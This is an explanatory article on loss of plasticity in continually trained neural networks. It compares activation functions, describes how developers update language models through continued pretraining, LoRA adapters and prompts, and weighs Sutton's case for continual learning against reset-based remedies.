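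The table gives average accuracy over all tasks, in per cent, for small networks trained with Adam.

| Activation | Permuted MNIST | MNIST, random labels | CIFAR-10, random labels | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 78.9 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 73.7 |
| GELU | 79.0 | 38.8 | 42.9 | 75.5 |
| SwiGLU | 77.7 | 31.2 | 83.1 | 63.6 |
| Leaky ReLU | 84.1 | 91.5 | 98.3 | 85.3 |
| Randomised Smooth-Leaky | 84.3 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 86.2 |

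Most of the benefit comes from the slope, since ordinary leaky ReLU does nearly as well as the new function. The best slopes were between 0.6 and 0.9, far above the 0.01 that many programs use by default. Performance fell again at slopes closer to 1, as expected, because a function with the same slope everywhere is linear.

GELU and SwiGLU, which many language models use, did poorly on these tests. But the choice of activation function hardly mattered when the data was fixed. On CIFAR-100 with all the classes available at once, ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU all scored between 72 and 73 per cent. When the classes arrived in stages, leaky ReLU scored 28.6 per cent and GELU 20.9. A developer who compared them only on fixed data would have no reason to choose the more plastic function.

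These networks had only two hidden layers of 100 units, sometimes preceded by two small convolutional layers, so the results may not carry over to large Transformers with normalisation and skip connections. Changing the activation function of a trained language model would disrupt what it has learned, so a developer would have to choose the new function before pretraining.

### How developers update large models

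Developers of language models mostly avoid loss of plasticity by not training one set of weights indefinitely. For a major update, they can train a new base model from scratch, which is the most expensive option.

Continued pretraining takes less compute than training a new model from scratch. The learning rate has usually fallen close to zero by the end of pretraining, so developers raise it over a short warm-up, train on the new text, and then lower it again. They also mix in some of the old data to limit forgetting. This may help plasticity too, because it makes the change less abrupt. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* suggests blending tasks this way even when the real change is sudden.

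Neither measure fully prevents loss of plasticity. The Zyphra models lost it despite a new warm-up for every language, and the three smallest also lost it when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

Another option is to freeze the model and train a small addition, called an adapter. The most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

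$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have about 131,000 weights, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in $W$. At first $A$ is random and $B$ is zero, so the adapter doesn't change the output, much like a newly reset unit in CBP.

A developer can create a new adapter for each task, so the trainable weights are new each time. But the base model itself learns nothing from these tasks, and someone has to store the adapters and choose the right one for each task. Merging each adapter into $W$ would avoid this, but then the base model's weights would keep changing, and it could lose plasticity.

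A developer can also leave all the weights unchanged and put new information in the prompt. The model can then use a company's documents or a programmer's code, but only while the text remains in its context. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues hope that continual learning will let coding agents adapt to new codebases without relying entirely on long prompts.

### Would an agent that never stops learning need resets?

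Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of CBP, rejects the idea of separating training from use. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

Their argument starts from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, which it must keep updating as its situation changes. A larger training set can't remove this need. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind CBP.

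Such an agent could not easily use the developers' workarounds. It can't stop to train a replacement from scratch, it can't store everything it has experienced, and its experience isn't divided into labelled tasks that could each have an adapter, so the same weights would have to keep learning for years.

Regularisation may be too blunt a way to keep a network trainable. It pulls on useful and useless weights alike, and someone has to choose its strength, which can matter a great deal, before knowing what the agent will encounter. L2 Init can return an unused unit to its starting weights, but that may not help if those weights weren't useful the first time. CBP keeps trying new weights while leaving the most useful units in place.

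Sutton's claim about forgetting is harder to defend, because CBP scores units only by their usefulness on current data, and it made forgetting worse in Jučas's experiments. But a utility score could also identify weights to protect, as it does in UPGD. The claim is more plausible if Sutton means this wider use of utility, though the score would still have to account for knowledge the agent hasn't needed for a long time.

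The case against resets is that simpler methods do as well in direct comparisons. L2 Init matched or beat CBP on most of Kumar and colleagues' benchmarks, and spectral regularisation did as well as full resets in simulated robots. When Lyle and colleagues added NaP to networks that already used other remedies, nearly all of them performed better and the differences between them shrank. ReDo was the exception, perhaps because its reset rule was designed for networks without normalisation.

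For language models, loss of plasticity may also come too late to matter much. The largest Zyphra model began to decline only after about 590 billion tokens, and larger models should last longer. If developers replace their base models regularly, each one only has to stay plastic until its successor is ready. In the meantime, training on old data again can protect earlier knowledge, which resets don't do. Freezing the weights also preserves the behaviour developers tested, whereas a model that kept updating its weights would need to be tested repeatedly.

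The disagreement is therefore largely about what kind of system to build. Regular replacement is reasonable for a company that keeps its data and can afford to retrain, but not for an agent that must carry on from its own experience. For such an agent, the evidence for either approach still comes from networks far smaller than the intended scale. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. That is more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the largest Transformer in which anyone has tested CBP over a long series of tasks.
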